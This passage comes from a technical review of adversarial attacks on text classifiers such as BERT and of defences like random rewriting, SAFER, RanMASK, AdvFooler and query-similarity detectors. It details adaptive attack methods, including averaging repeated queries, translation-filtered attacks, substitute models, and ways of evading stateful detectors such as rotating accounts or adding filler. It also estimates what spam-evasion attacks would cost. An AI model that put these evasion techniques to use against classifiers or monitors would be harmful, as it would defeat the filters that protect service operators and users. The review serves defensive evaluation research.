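When the attacker has 12 substitutes to choose from, the defended classifier's accuracy on IMDB stays within 12 points of its clean accuracy. With 50, the attacker fools the classifier on almost half of the reviews. The paper recommends that future attacks use tighter limits, because a long list of candidates is more likely to contain words that change the meaning. The recommendation is reasonable, but real attackers may not follow it.

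Rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. The defence also uses adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to give the right label even after a program has shifted the word vectors in a damaging direction. FreeLB++, an improved version of this training, reached 45.3% on IMDB against 50 substitutes without any rewriting, only about six points below the full defence. An older version reached 7.3%, so the apparent benefit of rewriting depends on which version of adversarial training it is compared with.

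*MaskPure*, which works in a similar way, reports success against attacks that change characters as well as those that change words.

### SAFER, RanMASK and noise inside the classifier

Li and colleagues included SAFER and RanMASK in their benchmark, and Hoang and colleagues later compared them with AdvFooler, which adds noise inside the classifier. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler:

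| Defence | AG News, Li and colleagues | AG News, Hoang and colleagues | IMDB, Li and colleagues | IMDB, Hoang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.7% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 54.6% | 22.0% | 35.8% |
| AdvFooler | not tested | 50.1% | not tested | 49.1% |

Both groups found that RanMASK worked better on news and SAFER worked better on long reviews. AdvFooler fell between them on AG News and nearly matched SAFER on IMDB. AdvFooler also made the attacker's search longer. On AG News, TextFooler averaged 701 queries against AdvFooler, compared with 333 against SAFER and 317 against BERT alone.

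AdvFooler worked best with a classifier that was already harder to attack. On AG News, it raised the accuracy of a BERT model trained with the InfoBERT method from 47.5% to 64.8% under TextFooler. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 51.7%. These results may be slightly optimistic because Hoang and colleagues used the test set to choose the amount of noise, limiting the drop in clean accuracy to about one point.

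SAFER's moderate scores are well below the 85.0% for Randomized Substitution and Vote, although both methods replace words with random synonyms and combine many versions. The different victim models may explain some of the gap, but Li and colleagues' results suggest another reason. In their main test, the defender had to use a different source of synonyms from the attacker's. When they let SAFER use the attacker's synonyms, its accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Randomized Substitution and Vote had a similar advantage, though a gain of about 15 points would explain only part of the gap.

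How a defence combines the results from its versions matters even more. Li and colleagues normally averaged the classifier's raw scores over 100 random versions of each news item. When they counted votes instead, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. RanMASK's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 68.6% with 5% of the words hidden, and from 37.9% to 47.9% with 90% hidden.

Most of that improvement occurs because TextFooler can't detect a swap's effect when the votes stay unanimous, so it stops trying to replace that word. The improvement was smallest for RanMASK with 90% of words hidden, whose votes are more often divided. Li and colleagues consider it unfair to compare voting defences with others until researchers have effective attacks on voting. Like Zeng and colleagues, they prefer tests that use the raw scores.

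Li and colleagues' benchmark also included FreeLB++, which reached 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB without changing the text. It beat both random rewriters on both datasets under TextFooler, but RanMASK beat it against BERT-Attack on AG News, 49.5% to 41.8%.

DiffuseDef combines adversarial training with noise and denoising inside the classifier. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, count only three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers. DiffuseDef works on the hidden state $h$, the list of vectors that BERT computes from the text, and leaves the wording unchanged. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to ordinary hidden states,

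$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so later steps contain more noise. An extra layer learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $h_t$ and $t$. When a text arrives, the system makes ten slightly noisy copies of its hidden state, removes the predicted noise from each in five steps, averages the copies and classifies the result. The hope is that denoising also removes the attacker's disturbance, because the layer has learned what ordinary hidden states look like.

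Li, Zhou and colleagues report that adding their layer to FreeLB++ raises accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. These gains of about 30 and 38 points are much larger than the gain AdvFooler's noise gave ordinary BERT on AG News, but the tests do not separate the effect of denoising from the effect of the random answers that the attacker receives.

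### Why the same attack gives different results

BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, with no defence at all, varies widely between papers:

| Test | Accuracy of BERT alone | Attack limits |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 10.2% | Li and colleagues' common limits |
| Gupta and colleagues | 17.3% (converted) | No query limit |
| Li and colleagues | 19.1% | Common limits |
| *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* | 19.4% | 50 substitutes per word |
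| The same paper | 32.8% | 12 substitutes per word |
| Hoang and colleagues | 36.8% | Common limits |

The two results with different numbers of substitutes come from the same paper, so they show directly that the limit on substitutes matters. A cap on changed words matters too. Belde and colleagues' attacks on news items changed about 28% of the words on average, so the common limit of 30% must cause some attacks to fail that would otherwise succeed.

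The common budget of $50n$ queries for a text of $n$ words hardly restricts TextFooler, whose worst case is only slightly higher, at $1 + n + 50n$. But it severely limits genetic and particle-swarm searches, which Li and colleagues left out of their benchmark because they were slow and performed poorly within the budget. Tests that follow this protocol therefore mostly show how well a defence resists greedy searches. Yoo and colleagues found that a particle swarm with unlimited queries can do much better.

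In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave attackers a far larger budget. They attacked models that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers, testing 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, a total of about 131,000 candidates. They warn that robustness "can seem misleadingly strong under weaker budgets". Their models score texts instead of assigning labels, but the warning also applies to a classifier tested with only a few thousand queries per text.

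The limits don't explain all of the disagreement. Three of the tests in the table reportedly follow the same protocol, yet their results on AG News are 10.2%, 19.1% and 36.8%. Each used a sample of 1,000 texts, so chance differences between samples should account for only two or three points. Different random seeds in training are also unlikely to be the cause, because the two copies of BERT that Si and colleagues attacked directly differed by only about two points. The three tests agree much better on IMDB, at 7.7%, 10.3% and 11.9%. Some difference in how the groups trained BERT or applied the limits on AG News may be responsible, but the papers don't establish this.

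A defence that keeps 50% of the texts correct in one paper may be no better than one that keeps 35% in another. The improvement over BERT within the same test is more informative. For RanMASK on AG News, it was 18.8 points in Li and colleagues' test and 17.8 in Hoang and colleagues', although the accuracies differed by almost 17 points between the two tests. The improvement can also vary between tests. SAFER scored 12.7 points above BERT in Li and colleagues' test but 3.0 points below it in Gupta and colleagues', where it used 30 candidate synonyms per word instead of 100 to save time.

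### Submitting the same text five times

Hoang and colleagues also tested AdvFooler against HLA, the label-only attack. To rule out texts that had fooled the system only by chance, they submitted each supposed adversarial text five more times and counted the attack as successful only if the most common label was wrong.

The paper doesn't name the dataset, but the accuracy of BERT alone before the attack fits AG News. The reported accuracy under attack and attack success rate imply that it was $58.3 / (1 - 0.3811)$, or 94.2%.

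| System | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Implied accuracy before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 58.3% | 38.1% | 94.2% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 0.7 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 93.1% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 0.9 | 83.3% | 9.5% | 92.0% |
| AdvFooler, noise scale 1.1 | 85.7% | 5.7% | 90.9% |

More noise somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary texts but defeats most of the attacks. HLA's repaired texts lie so close to the decision boundary that a chance wrong label can lead the attacker to restore one word too many, and the final text may then be on the correct side of the boundary.

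The majority rule is a sensible test of whether a text fools the system consistently, but many attackers don't need consistency. Suppose a text gets the wrong label on 36% of submissions, as "The plot is drab and predictable" did under the hypothetical noise. The majority of five labels is wrong only 25% of the time, so the test would usually count this text as a failed attack. A spammer whose message gets the wrong label at the same rate has an 89% chance of getting at least one of five copies through.

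## Attackers who adapt to the rewriter

The attackers in the live-query tests ran standard searches, and random answers misled them. An attacker who knows the answers are random can send the same text several times and average the scores.

### Averaging out the noise

If the noise in one answer has standard deviation $s$, the average of $r$ independent answers has noise of $s/\sqrt{r}$. To rank two words, the attacker compares the scores of the text with each word deleted. If the words' true importance scores differ by $\delta$, the attacker puts them in the right order with probability

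$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2/r}}\right), \qquad\text{so 95\% reliability needs}\qquad r = 2\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If two words' scores differ by 0.04 and $s = 0.10$, an attacker who queries each word once ranks them correctly 61% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 34 queries per word. In Gupta and colleagues' test, TextFooler averaged 334 queries per AG News item against unprotected BERT, so making every query 34 times would bring the total to about 11,000. Li and colleagues' common limits allow about 2,200 for an average news item.

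A careful attacker could manage with fewer repeats. In the invented review, "dull" and "predictable" differ by 0.17, and four repeats are enough to tell them apart even with noise of 0.14. Confusing two words that differ by only 0.04 does little harm to the search. The attacker could also skip the ranking and use repeats only to choose substitutes. Yoo and colleagues found that random order succeeds almost as often if the attacker may change more words.

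Some defences average out part of the noise that the attacker would otherwise have to remove by repeating queries. If the errors of the 25 versions in Randomized Substitution and Vote are independent, adding up their scores cuts the relative noise to a fifth. In the example above, $s$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the attacker needs two repeats instead of 34. Wang and colleagues credited much of that defence's success under live queries to uncertain answers, so it would be useful to test it against an attack that repeats each query only a few times.

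Label-only attackers need to repeat each query more times because their repaired texts lie close to the decision boundary. If a text gets the wrong label 60% of the time, the attacker must submit it about 65 times to have a 95% chance that the majority label is wrong.

An operator could defeat attackers who simply resubmit the same text by storing the first answer to each text and returning it every time. But that makes the random rewriting fixed, so an ordinary search can attack it directly.

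Averaging removes the noise but doesn't undo the rewriter's repairs. As $r$ grows, the attacker's average approaches the expected score over all the rewriter's random versions. If random synonyms move most altered texts back across the decision boundary, the attacker still has to find one that isn't moved back. The accuracy that remains under heavy averaging therefore shows how much of the protection comes from repair.

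### Expectation over transformation

The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where defenders tried random cropping, rescaling and similar changes. Hoang and colleagues credit Athalye and colleagues (2018) with the general method, called expectation over transformation. Instead of attacking one randomly changed image, the attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier on average over the random changes $t$. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

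$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla f(t(x)).$$

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by sampling. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, sometimes through randomness. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that averaging over random transformations can reduce a defended image classifier's accuracy under attack to zero.

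Researchers have found much smaller effects on text. In their section on limitations, Hoang and colleagues say that they did not consider an attacker who repeats queries to estimate importance scores. But an appendix to the same paper tests one against AdvFooler, their defence that adds noise inside the classifier. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Dataset and attack | BERT alone | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | Averaging, same query budget | Averaging, ten times the budget |
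|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

(For TextFooler on IMDB, the appendix gives 40.7% as the result of the ordinary attack. That is the main table's figure for BERT-Attack, so the table above uses the main table's 49.1%.)

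With the same query budget, averaging weakened the attack, which ran out of queries before it had changed enough words. With ten times the budget, averaging removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's benefit on AG News, but only 11% to 21% on IMDB. Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging is of limited practical use. The AG News results give little reason to trust the defence, though, because an attacker with enough queries brought accuracy down to within about five points of unprotected BERT's. The paper doesn't give the number of repeats, and accuracy on IMDB might have kept falling with a larger budget.

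Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested averaging against a rewriter. Their system uses a detector to flag suspicious texts, then replaces a quarter of the words in those texts with random synonyms. They also trained the classifier on randomly reworded texts. The adaptive attacker made five random versions of each candidate and averaged their scores. This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB. Across two attacks and four datasets, accuracy fell by at most 7.4 points.

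They argue that averaging helps less on text because most text attacks don't use gradients and because few altered texts may survive random rewording. The point about gradients is weak, since a greedy search also depends on comparing scores, and averaging makes any noisy comparison more reliable. The scarcity of surviving texts is a better explanation, but the experiment used too few repeats to establish it. Five repeats reduce the noise by just over half, and in the worked example they would raise the chance of ranking the two words correctly from 61% to only 74%. The attacker also reworded the candidates before submitting them, so the system may have reworded some a second time.

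Knowing about a defence doesn't help an attacker who keeps the same search method. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, defended classifiers by taking many random samples of a text's words or sentences and voting over the resulting labels. Attackers who didn't know about the sampling of words succeeded on 13% to 36% of texts. Attackers who included the sampling in their own copy of the system succeeded on 1% to 10% in most cases, in a smaller test of 100 texts per dataset. These lower figures mostly show that random answers disrupted a standard search, because the informed attackers could have ignored the sampling and done at least as well as the uninformed ones. Rusert and Srinivasan instead present them as evidence that the defence works even when attackers know about it.

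### Keeping only what survives translation

An attacker doesn't need to average results when the rewriter is fixed. Wang, Bao and colleagues took texts that TextFooler had already altered and translated them into another language and back, which raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 36.2% to 76.6%. When every query in the attack passed through the translator, accuracy was 36.0%, no better than without it. They suggest that the translation model is vulnerable to the attack. The search may also have kept the swaps that survived translation.

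Bhandari and Chen built this selection into an attack called NMT-Text-Attack, which can extend TextFooler, PWWS and other searches. It suits an attacker who can query the unprotected classifier and has a translation program, but can't query the two together. The search ranks words and proposes substitutes as usual. It then translates each altered text into one or more languages and back, and drops any that no longer fool the classifier.

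Because of the extra condition, NMT-Text-Attack had only 60.0% to 74.7% as many successes as the original attacks, depending on the attack and dataset. Bhandari and Chen say its texts are completely robust to the chosen languages, which follows because the attack discards any that are not. That guarantee applies only if the defender's translator gives the same output as the attacker's.

They also tested a language that the attacker had not used. They ran the search with two of French, German and Spanish and translated the results through the third:

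| Language left out of the search | NMT-Text-Attack texts that still fool BERT | TextFooler texts that still fool BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.9% | 50.6% |
| German | 74.1% | 52.0% |
| French | 67% | 50.8% |

Each text is therefore more likely to work against an unfamiliar translator, but the attacker has fewer texts. Suppose TextFooler fools BERT on 100 film reviews. About 51 of its texts would survive one round trip. NMT-Text-Attack would find about 71 texts, and about 71% of them, or 50, would survive a round trip through a language left out of the search. (This estimate combines results from two tests, and a search with only two languages might find a few more texts.) So the main benefit against an unfamiliar language is fewer wasted submissions. NMT-Text-Attack has a larger advantage against the languages it used, since fewer than 34 of TextFooler's 100 texts would probably survive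 all three.

NMT-Text-Attack usually changes more of the text. With TextFooler, the share of changed words rose from 16.1% to 19.3% on film reviews and from 41.4% to 56.3% on Yelp reviews. The original label may no longer be correct for a review with more than half its words changed. Bhandari and Chen report that the texts stay about as similar to the originals as before, but two of the three attacks have almost identical similarity scores on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

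Part of the increase may come from translation itself. In the printed pseudocode, the search returns the best translated version instead of the original candidate. If the program works that way, the attacker submits text that a translator has already smoothed, so a second translation has less to change.

### Attacks that rewrite whole sentences

An attack that rewrites the whole sentence in ordinary language leaves a paraphraser no odd words to replace. For example, an attacker could replace "The plot is dull and predictable" with "You can tell where the story is going long before it gets there". A paraphraser might return "You know well in advance how the story will end". Both versions criticize the film, but neither contains "dull" or a strange substitute for it. If the classifier relied on words like "dull", paraphrasing won't restore them, though it may still help when the text lies just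 past the decision boundary.

Static tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues only partly support this. The tests included SCPN, an older attack that paraphrases sentences. By the rough formula for the share of damage repaired, translation undid 72% of TextFooler's damage on SST-2 and 49% of SCPN's. But it undid only 52% of the damage from BERT-Attack, which also swaps words. Random synonyms repaired slightly more of SCPN's damage than of TextFooler's.

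Hoang and colleagues used live queries to test MAYA, an attack that rewords phrases as well as swapping words, on AG News. MAYA reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.8% with an average of 173 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 36.8% with 317. Under MAYA, SAFER raised accuracy to 17.0% and RanMASK raised it to 19.8%, far below their results against TextFooler. Nobody read the altered texts to check their meaning, so some of MAYA's extra successes may be paraphrases that no longer fit their original topic.

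More recent attacks use language models to rewrite the text. When GPT-4o paraphrased the output of such attacks in Sultana and colleagues' test, between 0% and 40% of the texts regained the right label. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. The attacker could make at most ten queries per claim and saw only true-or-false answers. The attack succeeded on 20.0%, 30.4% and 40.3% of claims against three systems built on language models, and on 97.0% against an older system that matches keywords.

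These figures may include some attacks that succeeded by chance. Systems built on language models can answer the same claim differently each time, so ten attempts give them ten chances to be wrong. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error don't cover this randomness. Submitting the original claim ten times would show how much randomness adds to the success rate. Bethany and colleagues automatically checked that the rewritten claims kept their meaning, but didn't have people read the final attack texts.

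They then used GPT-4o to simplify the altered claims. This reduced attack success by 40% to 65%, for example from 30.4% to 10.6% against one system. A rewriter can therefore do better when it targets a common feature of the attack's output, in this case complicated wording. However, the simplifier seems to have been tested only on claims the attack had already found. An attacker who could query the system through the simplifier would look for claims that stay misleading in plain language.

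### Using a substitute model

An attacker with a substitute model can run the entire search on it and submit only the finished text to the victim. The victim's random answers can't mislead the search because the search doesn't use them. The rewriter can then stop the attack only by repairing the submitted text.

A rewriter that protects a classifier well against live queries can protect it less well against texts found by attacking the unprotected classifier. Wang, Bao and colleagues tested a rewriter that substitutes random synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. Accuracy was 74.5% when TextFooler queried the protected system, but 59.6% when the rewriter was applied to texts TextFooler had found against the unprotected classifier. For BERT-Attack, the figures were 68.5% and 35.2%. An attacker with a copy of the classifier would therefore do better to attack the copy than to query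 through this rewriter. When the rewriter translates the text instead, querying through it works better.

Hoang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients. On AG News, AdvFooler kept 60.8% accuracy when HotFlip attacked the randomised model and 48.3% when it attacked the original model without noise. RanMASK did much better when the attacker used the original model, keeping 85.3% accuracy. RanMASK also retrains the classifier to cope with masked texts, so the original model was less like the defended one.

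In these tests the attacker had an exact copy of the unprotected classifier, which few real attackers would have. Attackers who use a less similar substitute can succeed much less often, as Si and colleagues found with retrained models.

Bethany and colleagues report even weaker transfer. They ran four older attacks, including TextFooler, on a substitute trained to classify political claims, then tested the altered claims on the fact-checking systems. The attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three modern systems. An attacker with a substitute could probably do better, because each search was limited to ten queries. TextFooler often needs more than that just to rank the words in a sentence, and queries to the attacker's own model don't count toward the limit on queries to the victim.

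Texts written by language models seem to transfer better. Sultana and colleagues took the ones that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama 3 and tested them on other classifiers, which accepted 68% to 100% of them. Some of the messages had been softened, and the classifiers may have been right to accept those.

### What a convincing test would include

Research on image defences now has a standard check for this problem. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defence must show that it doesn't succeed merely by obscuring gradients. The equivalent for a text rewriter is to send every query through the rewriter, repeat the queries, and increase both the number of repeats and the query budget until accuracy stops falling. Testing at only one budget can make averaging over repeated queries look harmful to the attacker, as happened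 with AdvFooler.

The same test should include attack texts finished against an unprotected copy of the classifier and against a less similar substitute. Researchers should count a text as lost if any of the attacks fools the protected system. An attacker can choose the best method, so extra knowledge or a larger budget should never raise the reported accuracy.

The attacks should also include at least one that draws its substitutes from a source the rewriter doesn't use and at least one that rewrites whole sentences. If the rewriter is fixed, the attacker should be able to run a similar one and discard the texts it repairs.

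When the rewriting is random, the researchers should submit each final text many more times and report how often it is misclassified, not just its most common label.

Li and colleagues already ask for clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the number of queries. Researchers should measure clean accuracy with the same rewriter and settings, and have people label both the original and altered texts.

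Hoang and colleagues come closest to this standard. They test averaging with a larger budget, attacks built on the original model, and an attack that rewords phrases. But they designed these tests for AdvFooler, which never changes the wording of the input.

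## What attack and rewriting cost in practice

Researchers usually attack a classifier on their own computers, where an extra thousand queries take only a little more time. People who attack a company's service have to pay for their queries or open accounts to send them, and the company can inspect everything they send. Rewriting adds to the company's expenses, because the rewriter processes every text, including unaltered ones.

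### Attacks on commercial services

*TextBugger* (2018) tested its attack on services that companies offered at the time. The attack looks for the sentences that matter most to the classifier, ranks their words by importance score, and tries five small changes to each word. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a similar one, or replace the whole word with a near neighbour. The last row of the table is for toxic comments and the others are for IMDB reviews:

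| Service | Attack success rate | Average seconds per text | Success after a spelling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 33 | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 99 | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 23 | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% | 5 | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 103 | 35.6% |

These services have had years to change, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. They are also weak evidence about synonym substitution, because most of the successful changes were misspellings. The spelling checker, a simple rewriter, stopped about two thirds or more of the successful attacks on film reviews. But it corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and according to the paper, attackers could use more of these.

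*ReinforceBug* (2021) argues that TextBugger's success rates are overestimates. In its own tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, compared with at most 8.6% in the tests above. TextBugger also altered 9% of the links in a collection of emails and 98% of those in tweets, although spammers need working links.

### The price of a search

Li and Yang estimated in 2022 that one adversarial example would cost $0.50 to $1 on Google's service. They assumed 1,000 queries of 500 characters each and counted them as 500 units of 1,000 characters. But Google rounds every sentiment request up to a whole unit, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* as of August 2026, so these queries would use 1,000 units. Google charges $1 per 1,000 units, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly, and the first 5,000 each month are free. The attack would therefore cost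 $1, or nothing if the attacker had enough of the free allowance left.

At that price, TextFooler's average number of queries against BERT would cost 17 cents for a single-sentence film review and 36 cents for a news item. Assuming six characters per word, including the space, an average IMDB review has about 1,300 characters, so each query would use two units and the whole search would cost $2.27. A particle-swarm search on the same kind of review would cost about $163, while a label-only attack with a budget of 50 queries on a short review would cost 5 cents. Attacking Google's classifier may take more or fewer queries than attacking BERT, so these are rough estimates. The free allowance would cover attacks on 14 news items a month.

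Random rewriting can make the search more expensive. Repeating every query 34 times to average out the noise, as in the earlier example, would raise the cost of attacking a news item from 36 cents to about $12. That is a lot to spend on one insulting comment, but very little for an advertisement that a spammer will send to a million people.

Many filters have no listed price per query because the company uses them only on its own platform. An attacker there has to submit each query as a post or message, and hundreds of nearly identical messages are easy to notice. Li and Yang compare sending so many queries to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone tries to overwhelm a server with requests.

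### Noticing repeated queries

TextFooler's queries usually differ from one another by only one or two words. Attacks on image classifiers also send very similar queries, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this similarity to detect them. Its detector stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely.

The 2019 detector examined each account separately. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, showed how an attacker could get round this by opening a new account after every ban. In one attack on an image classifier, the detector rejected only six of 328 queries and answered the other 322, which were enough for the attack to succeed. Their own detector, Blacklight, compares queries from all accounts. For text, it works as follows:

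1. Replace each word with its vector and round the numbers.
2. Slide a window along the result and compute a hash of each stretch. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the stretch changes.
3. Keep a fixed number of these hashes as the text's fingerprint.
4. Reject the text if it shares more than half of its fingerprint with any earlier text.

Suppose the window spans ten words. A 200-word review has 191 windows, and swapping one word changes at most ten of them, so the fingerprint barely changes. The attacker can't avoid detection by accumulating swaps, because each new version still closely resembles the one before it. But in a 20-word sentence, a swap near the middle changes ten of the 11 windows. A detector for short texts would need a much shorter window, and ordinary short messages might then match by chance.

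Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on IMDB reviews against TextBugger, TextFooler and a label-only attack. Without Blacklight, the attacks succeeded on 86% to 100% of the reviews. Blacklight detected every attack at the second query, and no attack succeeded when it rejected the queries it had detected. It wrongly rejected 0.49% of ordinary reviews.

The false alarms could be a larger problem for texts other than film reviews. Reviews by different people rarely share long passages, but newsletters, form letters and replies that quote an earlier message often do. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.49%, a service that handles a million ordinary texts a day would reject 4,900 of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch and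 shows how the detection rate trades off against false alarms.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the queries less similar. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks can adjust the size of their changes to stay below the similarity threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a lightweight attack that targets Blacklight's similarity measure by crafting queries that are close to each other but have different fingerprints. The paper's proposed detector also checks how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. It caught up to 100% of the attack queries with at most 6% false alarms, but it was tested on attacks designed for images.

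Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against adaptive attackers only on images. It held up well because changes large enough to hide the similarity between queries also made the classifier's answers less useful to the attacker's search. On text, an attacker could surround each query with different filler or paraphrase it before sending it. The filler would add noise to the scores, much as random rewriting does, but these tests don't show whether it would add enough to stop the attack.

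The operator can't store queries forever, and Li, Shan and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. A patient attacker could send one version of a text after each reset. With daily resets, TextFooler's search on an IMDB review would take about three years, but an attack that needs only 27 queries would take less than a month.

A detector of repeated queries also can't catch an attacker who develops the altered text on a substitute model and submits only the finished version. In the 2018 tests, film reviews altered to fool simple models run locally also fooled the online services and a Facebook model 14.5% to 39.5% of the time. A rewriter can still repair such a text, so the two defences complement each other. The detector should run before a random rewriter, since rewriting would hide the similarity between queries.

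### How much accuracy rewriting costs

A rewriter can turn correct labels into wrong ones, and the damage depends on both the method and the task. Gupta and colleagues measured clean accuracy for three defences that change the text: ATINTER, their trained rewriter; SAFER, which votes over random synonyms; and Rusert and Srinivasan's defence, which votes over random samples of the text. These are the changes in percentage points compared with BERT alone:

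| Task | Average words | ATINTER | SAFER | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG News) | 44.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Sentiment (short film reviews) | 21.6 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −8.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 9.4 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −15.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 33.9 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −42.1 |

ATINTER lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by at most half a point because it learned to leave them unchanged. On AG News, the loss is two of the 1,000 items tested.

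The tasks differ most clearly in the results for random samples. A news item about a football match will usually mention several players, teams or scores, so the topic remains clear when some of the words are missing. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, such as "dull". Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that the news items are longer. Length seems to matter, since the set with shorter film reviews lost about twice as much accuracy as the other set. But length can't explain the result for inference, where the texts are longer than the film reviews and accuracy fell to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

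In an inference task, the classifier judges how two sentences are related, so small changes in meaning matter. "She bought a car" implies "She bought a vehicle". If a rewriter changes "vehicle" to "truck", the second sentence no longer follows from the first, even though the two words are closely related. Deleting a "not" can have the same effect.

Removing words is a harsher change than rewording them, so these figures probably overstate the damage a careful paraphraser would do. SAFER, which replaces words with synonyms and keeps the text's length, also did worst on inference. But it lost slightly more on news topics than on either set of film reviews, so sentiment classification is not always more fragile than topic classification. A direct comparison would require running the same paraphraser on ordinary texts from all three tasks.

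SAFER's clean accuracy on AG News was 0.7 points below BERT's in tests by Hoang and colleagues, but 3.7 points below in Gupta and colleagues' test. Training may explain the difference. Hoang and colleagues describe SAFER as also training the classifier on randomly changed texts, while Gupta and colleagues list it among defences that leave the classifier as it is. If so, an operator can avoid much of the loss by retraining the classifier, but then can't just place the rewriter in front of an existing one.

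RanMASK, which hides random words, lost more clean accuracy. On AG News, it scored 90.1% with BERT, five points below BERT alone. (The paper reports a drop of 4.06 points, which doesn't match its baseline of 95.14%.) With RoBERTa, the loss was 4.6 points. On IMDB, RanMASK slightly raised clean accuracy with both models, so masking alone doesn't explain the loss on AG News. Long reviews may contain enough repeated evidence to make up for the hidden words.

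Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Let $L$ be the accuracy lost on ordinary texts, $G$ the accuracy gained on attacked ones, and $a$ the share of texts that are attacked. If all errors matter equally, the rewriter raises overall accuracy when

$$aG > (1-a)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Against TextFooler on AG News, ATINTER gains about 52 points of accuracy on attacked texts and loses 0.2 on unattacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy if more than 0.4% of the texts are attacked. RanMASK gains 17.8 points and loses 5.0, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 22% are attacked. ATINTER's threshold is very uncertain because its loss is so small, but even a loss of one point would raise the threshold only to about 2%. An operator who cares much more about missed spam than about lost newsletters could accept a larger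 loss on unattacked texts.

### When the label depends on the wording

Some classifiers rely on evidence in the wording itself. A detector of machine-written text, for example, may check whether the words are unusually predictable under a language model. A paraphrase can remove that evidence while preserving the text's meaning.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested whether paraphrasing could protect such detectors. They paraphrased each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents five times, then scored the paraphrases instead of the originals. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

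The defence made detection worse whether or not there was an attack. It lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on word probabilities, from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when someone had already paraphrased the machine texts to evade detection. The AUROC of a simpler detector that uses only the average probability of the words fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

Paraphrasing narrowed the gap between Fast-DetectGPT's average scores for machine and human texts from 4.80 to 1.18. The machine texts averaged 4.56 before paraphrasing and −0.50 after, while the human texts averaged −0.24 before and −1.68 after. The same program had rewritten every text, removing much of what had distinguished the original authors.

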